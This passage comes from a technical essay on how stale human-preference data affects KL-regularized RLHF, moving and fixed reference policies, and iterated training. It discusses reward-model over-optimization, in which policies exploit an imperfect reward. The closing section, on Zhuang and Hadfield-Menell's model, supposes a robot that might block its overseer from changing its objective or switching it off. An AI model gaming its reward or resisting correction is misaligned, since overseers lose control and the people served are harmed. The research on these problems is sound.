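The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for $j$ is unbiased, so the average disappointment on the left can't be negative. It is positive if noise sometimes changes the choice.

For three equally good options whose estimates have independent Gaussian errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, and for ten it is 1.54. The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. If three true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first printed, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The chooser still picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

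When all the estimates are equally reliable, the curse makes developers expect too much but doesn't lead them to choose badly. Shrinking every estimate toward a common mean by the same factor corrects the overestimate without changing the ranking. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to choose among options tested in randomized experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value accurately or to minimize regret.

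Accounting for differences in the reliability of reward estimates can change the ranking of answers. Suppose that the rewards of answers in general have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate of 0.7 for B is based on many comparisons and has a standard error of 0.1. The estimate of 1.0 for C is based on few, because the old policy rarely gave that answer, and has a standard error of 0.4. The expected reward of each answer lies a fraction $0.2^2/(0.2^2+\text{error}^2)$ of the way from 0.5 to its estimate. This fraction is 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, so the expected rewards are 0.66 and 0.60, and B should rank above C. More generally, the answer with the highest estimate is disproportionately likely to be one that developers know little about.

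Drift adds to the curse when rewards revert to a mean, but not when they follow a random walk. Under mean reversion, a high old reward partly reflects temporary enthusiasm, so choosing the top answer tends to select one whose reward will fall. In a random walk, later changes are unrelated to the estimate, so there is no such selection.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". This requires a prior, and Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when analysts use the same data to pick the winner and to measure it. Their method, developed for online experiments at Meta, reduces this sensitivity by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor.

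### Where the premises fail

Not knowing the drift process doesn't by itself defeat the Bayesian's argument, because a developer can average over possible processes too. In the example with the fashion and the lasting favourite, under a random walk the expected reward is 0.8 for the fashion and 0.7 for the favourite, while under reversion it is 0.55 and 0.65. With equal credence in both processes, each answer has an expected reward of 0.675. A developer who thinks reversion is more likely than not should choose the lasting favourite outright.

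That still requires probabilities, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where they are supposed to come from. His alternative is to set a lowest acceptable value $q$ and choose the option that would still meet it under the largest error. If $s(a)$ expresses how uncertain the reward of answer $a$ is relative to the others, the tolerable error is

$$\frac{\sum_a\pi(a)\,\hat r(a)-q}{\sum_a\pi(a)\,s(a)}.$$

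Suppose $s$ is 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C. If the requirement is 0.5, B tolerates an error of 2 units and C only 1.25, so B is more robust. If the requirement is 0.65, B tolerates 0.5 and C 0.875, so C is more robust. The rule's choice depends on a threshold that someone has to pick, but the rule needs no probabilities.

The rule doesn't lead to a KL penalty either. If every answer is equally uncertain, it picks the greedy policy. If uncertainty varies between answers, at least one optimal policy still always gives a single answer, because a ratio of two averages can't exceed the highest ratio among the answers being averaged. The adversary from the previous section also doesn't need a drift process, but the changes it may make depend on the reference policy's probabilities rather than on anything developers know about people.

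Others object to maximizing expected value because they think a small chance of disaster deserves extra weight. Expected value already accounts for part of this concern. If an answer with a stale reward of 0.8 has a 1 percent chance of now being worth −10, and is otherwise still worth 0.8, its expected reward is 0.69, so an answer that is certainly worth 0.7 beats it. A developer who uses $\hat r$ as the expected reward misses this because $\hat r$ doesn't reflect the small chance of a very bad outcome.

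To take the tail into account, developers need a distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir derive one from prior knowledge and an expert's actions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws a set of likely reward functions from this kind of distribution. A cautious developer could test a policy against the few percent of these functions under which it scores worst, as well as against their mean.

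This kind of risk aversion is a good reason to avoid particular answers, but a KL penalty doesn't rule out any particular answer. At $\lambda=3.4$, the regularized policy gives C 23 percent of the time, nearly five times as often as the reference policy. The penalty only limits this increase, even if C might be disastrous.

The reply I find hardest to dismiss would be about irreversible actions, were it not that it supports a different remedy.

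Suppose one option yields a reward of 0.8 this year and either 1.2 or 0.4 next year, with equal probability, but can't be undone. Another yields 0.7 each year and leaves the developer free to switch. Committing to the first option now yields an average total of 1.6 over the two years. Starting with the second yields 0.7 in the first year and then either 1.2 or 0.7, for an average total of 1.65. The option with the lower immediate reward is better because it lets the developer use information that arrives later.

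The greedy choice fails here because the calculation above assumed that the policy learns nothing after training. Planning that accounts for later learning still maximizes expected value, and it favours the reversible option. A KL penalty favours the actions that the reference policy takes often, whether or not they are reversible.

### How much preferences drift in practice

Much of this depends on facts about people, and the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues provides some, though over a short period. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five.

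Keswani and colleagues measured instability by how often people reversed their answer to a repeated comparison and by how much the decision rules fitted to consecutive sessions disagreed. Of the 404 participants, 153 (38 percent) were unstable on both measures, 147 were stable on both, and 104 were unstable on only one. These shares don't show how common unstable preferences are, because the study split participants at the median on each measure, so about half had to count as unstable on each, however steady people were.

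The change in prediction error over time is more informative. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on one session of a participant's answers and tested it on the later sessions. The table gives the error rates from their regression, taking its logarithms to be natural:

| Session used for training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable in both ways: initial error | 13.9% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 13.6% |
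| Added error per doubling of questions since training | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unstable in both ways: initial error | 24.3% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 19.5% |
| Added error per doubling of questions since training | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

For unstable participants, the model trained on the first session gets about 6.6 percentage points worse over the 240 questions of four later sessions. The initial gap between the two groups is larger, at 10.4 points. So the models go out of date within days, but most of the extra error for unstable participants is there from the start and would remain even if developers repeated the same questions every week.

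These results don't show which drift process is closest to the truth. Under a random walk, the rules fitted to two sessions should disagree more and more as the time between them grows, whereas under reversion to a personal mean, the disagreement should level off. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell with time, but the correlation was only −0.12, and even the participants who completed every session took just over eight days on average.

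The move to simpler rules mentioned earlier, which occurred among participants who gave steady answers, counts against a pure random walk. If that move reflects considered judgement rather than fatigue, the change has a predictable direction, and the expected current reward should give a person's most important feature more weight than the old estimate does.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

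If developers have comparisons from several dates, they can correct the estimate by giving the older ones less weight. Son and colleagues do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the KL-regularized policy to express the reward through the policy:

$$\hat r(a)=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\text{constant}.$$

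It then adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit people's recorded choices. The non-stationary version, NS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by a factor such as 0.95 for each time step that has passed since the comparison. At that rate, a comparison counts half as much after about 13.5 steps.

Son and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7b-chat on data with simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one dataset, answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from typical US opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences in more than 60 percent of test pairs, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt didn't noticeably help ordinary DPO.

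In other tests, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model to another. NS-DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, because NS-DPO discounts older comparisons by a factor of 0.95 per step. If the switch comes after step 80, the 20 percent of comparisons that reflect the new preferences receive about 65 percent of the weight. When nothing changed, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO, so discounting did little harm.

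All the methods used the same reference model and the same penalty, equivalent to $\lambda=10$, so the improvement came from a better estimate, not a difference in penalty strength. However, the tests measured how well the implied rewards ranked pairs of existing answers, not the quality of the answers the trained models wrote.

Correcting for changing preferences also takes more data. Son and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, regret with the correction falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons, while standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$ when preferences are fixed. Halving the regret therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many.

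Discounting everything by age also discards information about preferences that haven't changed. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this with a small model that chooses among the responses of 21 language models for 1,500 users. When its prediction of a user's rating is unusually far off, the model lowers its confidence in the features involved in that prediction but not in the others. Under moderate simulated drift, it scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate.

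In their experiment, models that received no updates after the drift did worse than random choice, scoring 0.480 against 0.537. The simulation flipped the affected users' preferences, so it resembles the collapse much more than it resembles a random walk.

Every correction of this kind needs some recent feedback. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that such feedback is necessary when preferences switch at an unknown time. In the proof, a policy chooses between two actions, and the better one changes at a moment chosen uniformly from $T$ rounds. At round $t$ the switch has happened with probability $t/T$, so without feedback even the best guess is wrong with probability $t/T$ or $1-t/T$, whichever is smaller. Such a policy is therefore wrong in at least about a quarter of all rounds on average, however the developer sets a penalty. A policy that uses feedback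 to correct itself after its first mistake makes about one mistake per switch.

The form of the feedback can matter too. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies a reward model that adapts to new people from examples in its input, without retraining. The paper proves that a one-layer version can remain biased even with unlimited comparisons, and that adding people's response times removes the bias. The bias arises because this model converts choices into rewards with a fixed linear rule, while the true relationship is curved. Refitting a Bradley–Terry model to enough varied comparisons would avoid this bias.

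### Old feedback and a better reference policy

Feedback can also be out of date because the system has improved. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in machine translation at Amazon. Human editors had corrected the output of older translation systems, and the company wanted to use those corrections to train a much stronger model with 120 billion parameters. The corrected translations were mostly worse than what the new model already produced, but they were better in a few respects, such as following the style guide. People's preferences had not necessarily changed, so this is closer to distribution mismatch than to drift.

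Their method, StalePO, combines three ingredients. It tends to make both the old translation and its corrected version less likely, and the old one more so, which teaches the model the direction of the correction without making it imitate the result. An anchor penalizes the model if its own original translation becomes less likely than before training. A further penalty limits how far the probabilities move at each token. For English to Hindi, Dhaipule and colleagues trained on about 24,000 corrections selected for style and punctuation, and tested on 5,000 passages. The table shows the change in the share of passages that passed all seven quality checks by an AI judge:

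| Training method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Imitating the corrected translations | +1.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | −0.4 |
| Lowering both translations only | +0.6 |
| Anchor only | −0.2 |
| Token-level penalty only | +0.5 |
| Lowering both, with the anchor | +7.4 |
| All three (StalePO) | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 passages and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the AI judge's ratings and 3.5 in the translators', mostly because of minor untranslated passages. For English to Turkish, with unselected corrections, StalePO gained 4.6 points and ordinary DPO lost 0.2. Each method had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary between runs.

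Here, anchoring the policy to the reference policy clearly helped. Lowering both translations gained 7.4 points with the anchor and almost nothing without it. The reference policy was the new model, which was better than the old corrections in most respects, so the anchor preserved knowledge missing from the feedback. In the running example, when the old default falls, the same kind of anchor preserves a fault.

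Dhaipule and colleagues note that their method has nothing to learn from if the new model is better in every respect. They recommend imitating the corrections instead if those are better throughout.

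## How fixed and moving reference policies affect the speed of adaptation

Developers usually train a deployed system more than once, collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward before each new round. The penalty then affects both how far the policy moves and how many rounds it needs to catch up with a change. A moving anchor, which penalizes distance from the previous round's policy, slows adaptation, as regularization is commonly thought to do. A fixed anchor alone causes no delay, and adding one to a moving anchor can speed up recovery.

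### One anchor at a time

For two answers $x$ and $y$, let $\ell=\log\pi(x)/\pi(y)$ be the log-odds, which are zero when the policy gives both equally often. Let $g_t$ be the reward of $x$ minus the reward of $y$, as fitted in round $t$.

With a fixed anchor, and training that reaches the optimum in every round, the formula for the KL-regularized policy gives

$$\ell_{t+1}=\ell_{\text{ref}}+\lambda g_t.$$

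With a fixed reference policy, earlier rewards do not affect the current policy. If people preferred $x$ for 100 rounds and now prefer $y$ just as strongly, the log-odds change from $\ell_{\text{ref}}+\lambda g$ to $\ell_{\text{ref}}-\lambda g$ in one round. The penalty limits the size of the response but does not delay it. In the collapse, one refresh at $\lambda=3.4$ raises current value from 0.469 to 0.574, and further refreshes do not raise it any more.

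With a moving anchor of weight $1/\eta$, the policy from the last round takes the place of the reference:

$$\ell_{t+1}=\ell_t+\eta g_t.$$

With a moving reference policy, past rewards add up. After 100 rounds with a reward gap of $g$, the log-odds have grown by $100\,\eta g$. If the gap then reverses, each new round removes $\eta g$, so the policy needs 100 rounds to return to its starting point. A larger step size $\eta$ doesn't shorten this, because it also increases the amount to undo. If the new preference is only half as strong as the old one, the return takes 200 rounds.

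While the reward stays the same, $n$ rounds with a moving anchor produce exactly the KL-regularized policy at $\lambda=n\eta$. A moving anchor therefore limits the size of each step but not the total distance, and the policy drifts toward the greedy one as $n$ grows.

### Both anchors together

Training can use both penalties. Magnetic mirror descent, which *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) developed mainly for two-player games, does this with a fixed "magnet" policy. Each round maximizes

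$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

To solve this, collect everything that multiplies $\pi(a)$:

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[r_t(a)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)+\frac1\eta\log\pi_t(a)\Big]-\Big(\alpha+\frac1\eta\Big)\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

This has the same form as the problem with one anchor. The log-probabilities of the best policy equal the square bracket divided by $\alpha+1/\eta$, up to a constant, so

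$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\big[\pi_t\;e^{\eta r_t}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\alpha}\big]^{1/(1+\eta\alpha)}.$$

*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) gives the same closed form. Write $f=1/(1+\eta\alpha)$. If the policy starts at the reference, its log-odds after $n$ rounds are

$$\ell_n=\ell_{\text{ref}}+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}f^{\,i}\,g_{n-i}.$$

Each round multiplies the influence of every earlier reward by $f$, so the sum becomes an average that gives recent rewards more weight. If the gap $g$ is constant, the log-odds settle at $\ell_{\text{ref}}+g/\alpha$, the same value they would reach with only the fixed anchor at $\lambda=1/\alpha$. The step size affects only how fast they reach this value.

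Now let the gap reverse after the policy has settled, and suppose the reference gives both answers equally often. After $k$ more rounds the log-odds are $(g/\alpha)(2f^k-1)$, which reach zero when $f^k=1/2$, or

$$k=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+\eta\alpha)}.$$

For $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is $\ln2/\ln1.05\approx14$ rounds. The table shows what happens after 100 rounds that favour $x$ by one point of reward, with the same step size:

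| Fixed-anchor weight $\alpha$ | Log-odds after 100 rounds | Probability of the worse answer | Rounds to get back to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | practically zero | 100 |
| 0.05 | 19.8 | 2 in a billion | 14 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.7% | 4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 27% | 1 |

Weak regularization toward a fixed reference policy loses almost no value here and cuts the recovery time to a seventh, because it keeps the policy from becoming extremely confident and so leaves it less to unlearn. Strong regularization loses more value because it makes the policy give the worse answer over a quarter of the time.

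The even reference matters because a fixed anchor speeds recovery only if the reference doesn't favour the old answer too strongly. If the reference favours the old answer by 100 to 1, the reversal takes about 20 rounds with $\alpha=0.05$, about 14 with $\alpha=0.1$, and about 18 with $\alpha=0.2$. With $\alpha=0.25$ it never happens, because the pull toward the reference outweighs the new preference.

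In the running example, the reference favours B over C by seven to one, which helps after the collapse. Suppose that developers train for 100 rounds while people still like C, with $\eta=1$ wherever there is a moving anchor and $\alpha=0.05$ wherever there is a fixed one. People then turn against C, and every later round uses the new reward:

| | Moving anchor only | Both anchors | Fixed anchor only |
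|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of C over B before the change | over a trillion to 1 | 55 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| First round in which B is more likely than C | 47 | 6 | 1 |
| Total value lost after the change | 28.4 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The last row is the total regret over all rounds, including the one in which people change their minds. Before the change, all three policies give C at least 98 percent of the time, so they earn nearly the same value. The moving anchor needs fewer than 100 rounds because people now prefer B by 0.6, twice their earlier margin for C.

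### What the calculation leaves out

The formula updates every answer exactly, including answers that the policy never gives, but real training mostly learns from sampled answers. After 100 rounds with only a moving anchor, the policy gives B about once in 1.5 trillion attempts, so training would almost never sample B and could not learn that people prefer it. Recovery could take far longer than 47 rounds or fail altogether. With both anchors, the policy still gives B about once in 56 attempts.

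The time a round takes also varies. Once developers have refitted the reward, they can run 47 updates one after another, and the delay uses computing time but no fresh feedback. The delay matters more when each update has to wait for new feedback, as in a recommendation system that learns from its users every day.

The calculation also has one abrupt change, a single step per episode and no shared parameters. One possible improvement is to weaken the fixed anchor over time, but *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for games with hidden information, reports no known convergence results for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet changes or its weight shrinks. With a constant weight and a uniform magnet, the method settles at an equilibrium that an opponent can still exploit to some degree, so the anchor has a lasting drawback in games too.

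### Averaging cancels noise and keeps old preferences

A moving anchor has a real advantage when reward or value estimates are noisy. Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, showed that a KL penalty toward the previous policy implicitly averages all past value estimates. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, restate the resulting bound. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the error in round $j$, $q_{\max}$ the largest value estimate, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions, and $1/\eta$ the weight of the penalty. After $k$ rounds, the policy's long-run values fall short of the best possible ones by at most

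$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac1k\left(\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j\Big\|_\infty+2q_{\max}+\frac{\gamma\ln|\mathcal A|}{\eta}\right).$$

The bound depends on the size of the summed errors, so positive and negative errors can cancel. If the errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.03. But if the estimate is 0.3 too high in every round, the average error is still 0.3.

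When preferences drift, an average of past rewards becomes outdated. After 100 rounds under old preferences and 20 under new ones, five sixths of an equally weighted average still comes from the old preferences. Averaging smooths out differences between rewards, whether they come from noise or from people changing their minds.

Adding a fixed anchor makes old estimates fade faster, but less of the noise is averaged out. If errors are independent, the fading average is as steady as an equal average of $1+2/(\eta\alpha)$ estimates. For $\eta=1$, that is 41 estimates at $\alpha=0.05$, where reversal takes 14 rounds, and 11 estimates at $\alpha=0.2$, where it takes 4. A fixed anchor with full re-optimization uses only the latest estimate, so it responds immediately to both real changes and noise.

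Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, analyse the same update with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability and is equivalent to a fixed anchor on a uniform reference policy. They prove that errors average out and that a heavier penalty toward the previous policy slows convergence. Their algorithm keeps only the last $M$ value estimates. On simplified Atari games, a larger $M$ improved performance up to a point, after which results were close to those with full memory. Davey and colleagues introduced the limit to save computation, but it would also remove an old preference's influence entirely after $M$ rounds. They did not test it on changing rewards.

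Kitamura and colleagues vary the penalty instead. In one of their mazes, they add a large random error every 100 rounds. Learning fails to converge with a light penalty and converges slowly with a heavy one, so their method makes the penalty heavier when errors are large and then lets it decay. It estimates the errors from the gap between predicted and observed values. A real change in rewards would also widen that gap, so the method would probably slow adaptation when the policy needed to change.

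*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes versions of RLHF that use extra terms or memories to preserve what the model learned from earlier preferences. The survey points out that when alignment targets change, the main problem is conflict between preferences, not merely forgetting. Preventing forgetting makes sense only if the old preferences still deserve to count.

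### Restarting or continuing in iterated RLHF

Experiments with repeated training show how far these formulas apply to language models, although most of these experiments keep preferences fixed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training a policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. As in the earlier over-optimization experiments, a larger fixed reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaced human judges, so preferences did not drift. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

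Wolf and colleagues compared starting each round from the base model, from the previous round's policy, and from a mixture of a round's starting and final parameters. With the mixture, and so also with the previous round's policy, the KL penalty was measured against the policy that the round started from, so the reference policy changed between rounds. But the penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so the starting point probably mattered more than the penalty.

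Restarting from the base model was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. The log-odds model predicts the same problem because confidence builds up, and later rounds have to undo it before they can improve the policy. Mixing parameters gave steady improvement on average, and worked better with the larger reward model, but the most over-optimized runs still did not recover.

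Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest true reward, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, did somewhat worse. All three methods did much better than a single round, where true reward turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

The advantage of pooling may disappear if preferences change. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the latest one, and every old comparison was still correct. If preferences had changed just before that round, three quarters of the pooled comparisons would have reflected the old preferences, and developers would have had reason to give older comparisons less weight. Restarting from the base model seems safer when preferences drift, because earlier rounds then affect the new policy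 only through the data.

A reward model can be refit without new information about people. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model on the original comparisons during training, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy is likely to produce. In the running example at $\lambda=5$, a comparison of B with C would count about 11.5 times as much as before training, and a comparison of A with B about a fifth as much. Their method did better than standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot tasks. It corrects distribution mismatch, but the old labels would still record that people like C.

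### Moving the reference during training

Some methods update the reference within a single training run. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) did this for DPO, IPO and KTO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. One version blends the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step, and the other replaces the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, such as every 512 steps. They argue that ordinary DPO can get stuck lowering the probabilities of good and bad answers alike, which shifts probability to text unlike anything in the data, and that updating the reference lets training escape this.

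On a summarization task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, moving the reference policy raised win rates by 8.4 percent for DPO, 14.3 percent for IPO and 15 percent for KTO. On general benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gains were 9.5 points for DPO, 15.1 for IPO and 2.3 for KTO. Policies trained with a moving reference also received better quality ratings at the same KL divergence from the original model.

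The comparisons in these tests never changed, but the same method could do harm if the comparisons were outdated. As with any moving reference, $n$ exact fits, each using the previous result as its reference, are equivalent to optimizing the stale reward at strength $n\lambda$. That would help in the mild fall, but in the collapse it would take the policy past its peak while each fit still seemed to stay close to its reference.

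*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty toward the original model with one toward the current policy. The original model gets a share $\alpha$ of the total penalty weight, and the current policy gets the rest. This is equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the two, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. Each update then multiplies the influence of old rewards by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a value tested in the paper, an exact version of the method would reverse a preference in about seven updates if the reference gave both options equal probability.

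They first added the second KL penalty to PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, which already limits each update by clipping. On a helpfulness task, the win rate against the starting model rose from 80.9 to 88.4 percent with two penalties and no clipping, and to 90.4 percent with two penalties and clipping. Their full method, DAR, also replaces reinforcement learning with a weighted form of imitation. It averaged a 92.4 percent win rate over three tasks, compared with 85.2 for the best alternative. Most of that lead came from summarization, where it scored 98.3 against 83.0. On harmlessness the scores were 85.8 and 85.5. The PPO comparison is better evidence about the effect of the reference policies, because DAR also changes the training method.

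Results kept improving as the fixed anchor's share was reduced, until the share reached zero. With no fixed anchor, the model wrote needlessly long answers, and 8 percent of them had no proper ending. This fits the log-odds model, in which even a small fixed anchor limits the total movement but a moving anchor alone does not. The results show that a small fixed anchor limits the exploitation of an imperfect reward. They don't show how fast the policy would recover from a change in the source of the reward, because He and colleagues kept that source fixed throughout.

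### Pausing while preferences change

In *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) study rewards that change. Their opening example is a recommendation system whose user's preference will change from one item to another at an unknown time. If the change is equally likely at any moment, the best policy without feedback recommends the old item until halfway and then switches completely to the new one. It is wrong a quarter of the time, as in the earlier proof that feedback is necessary. A policy that shifts its recommendations at a steady rate is wrong a third of the time, so constant adjustment can be worse than waiting.

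The algorithm divides time into intervals. In each one, it forecasts the action values for the end of the interval, updates the policy toward that forecast for part of the interval, and holds the policy fixed for the rest. Each update raises the old policy's probabilities to a power below one and multiplies them by the exponential of the scaled forecast. This is the two-anchor update with a uniform reference policy.

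Lee and colleagues bound dynamic regret, the total shortfall from whatever policy is best at each moment. If the environment never changes, the bound is lowest when the algorithm updates its policy without pausing. If the environment changes, a pause of some length lowers the part of the bound that comes from change, and often the total. In their example, the reward changes abruptly within a six-second interval, and that part falls from 3 to 1 when the algorithm updates the policy for four seconds and holds it fixed for two.

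This result is weaker evidence than the recommendation example. The bound depends on change measured from the start of each phase, so splitting an interval into an updating phase and a holding phase restarts the measurement, even though the environment behaves the same way. Here too, a lower upper bound does not necessarily mean lower regret.

The experiments combine pausing with forecasting. In a small grid world where the goal moved after 10,000 steps, ordinary Q-learning did not find the new best route in the remaining steps, while the version with forecasts found it shortly after step 15,000. Lee and colleagues then tested two simulated robots with changing rewards, using 36 combinations of settings. Forecasting usually gave higher average rewards than the standard algorithm. Among the forecasting versions, updating all the time was not always best, and only this comparison bears on pausing.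 None of the experiments involved people or language models.

### Updating an incomplete objective

An objective can also go out of date because the system has changed the world, even if people's underlying values stay the same. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that optimizes only some of the attributes a person cares about. Improving one attribute eventually uses up resources that others need. The paper proves that any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off under two broad conditions: extreme states are always either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

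In their example, a content platform's designers care equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two attributes start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below zero. Total utility is then 16. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement first raises utility to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, which lowers utility to about 14.1.

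A person who can change the objective along the way avoids the decline. At each update, the person gives the robot the attributes that currently matter most, measured by how much utility each one adds per unit of resources. At the start these are revenue and engagement, at 0.5 each, compared with 0.07 for the others. When all four attributes equal 5, they matter equally, and the person stops the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every step before that point increases utility, provided that:

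- the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to improve one in its objective
- it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the objective
- the person knows which attributes currently matter most
- utility is smooth and has diminishing returns, and the resource constraint is smooth and convex
- the robot doesn't prevent the person from changing the objective or switching it off.

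Without the efficiency condition, the robot could gain a tiny amount on one attribute by destroying a huge amount of another, and switching it off immediately would give the best guarantee. To reach the best possible state, the robot must also leave every omitted attribute unchanged, and the person must repeatedly give it the attributes that matter most and least.

A moving reference policy could help to meet the speed condition, since it limits how far the policy moves in each round. The reward estimate would still need to be updated, because a slow robot with a fixed objective eventually reaches the same bad state as a fast one.

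The person's utility function never changes in this model. The proof works one interval at a time, so it would still guarantee an improvement within each interval if the person changed their mind only between intervals and then updated the objective. If they change their mind during an interval, the objective is out of date, and the guarantee holds only if the attributes in it still matter more than the ones it leaves out.
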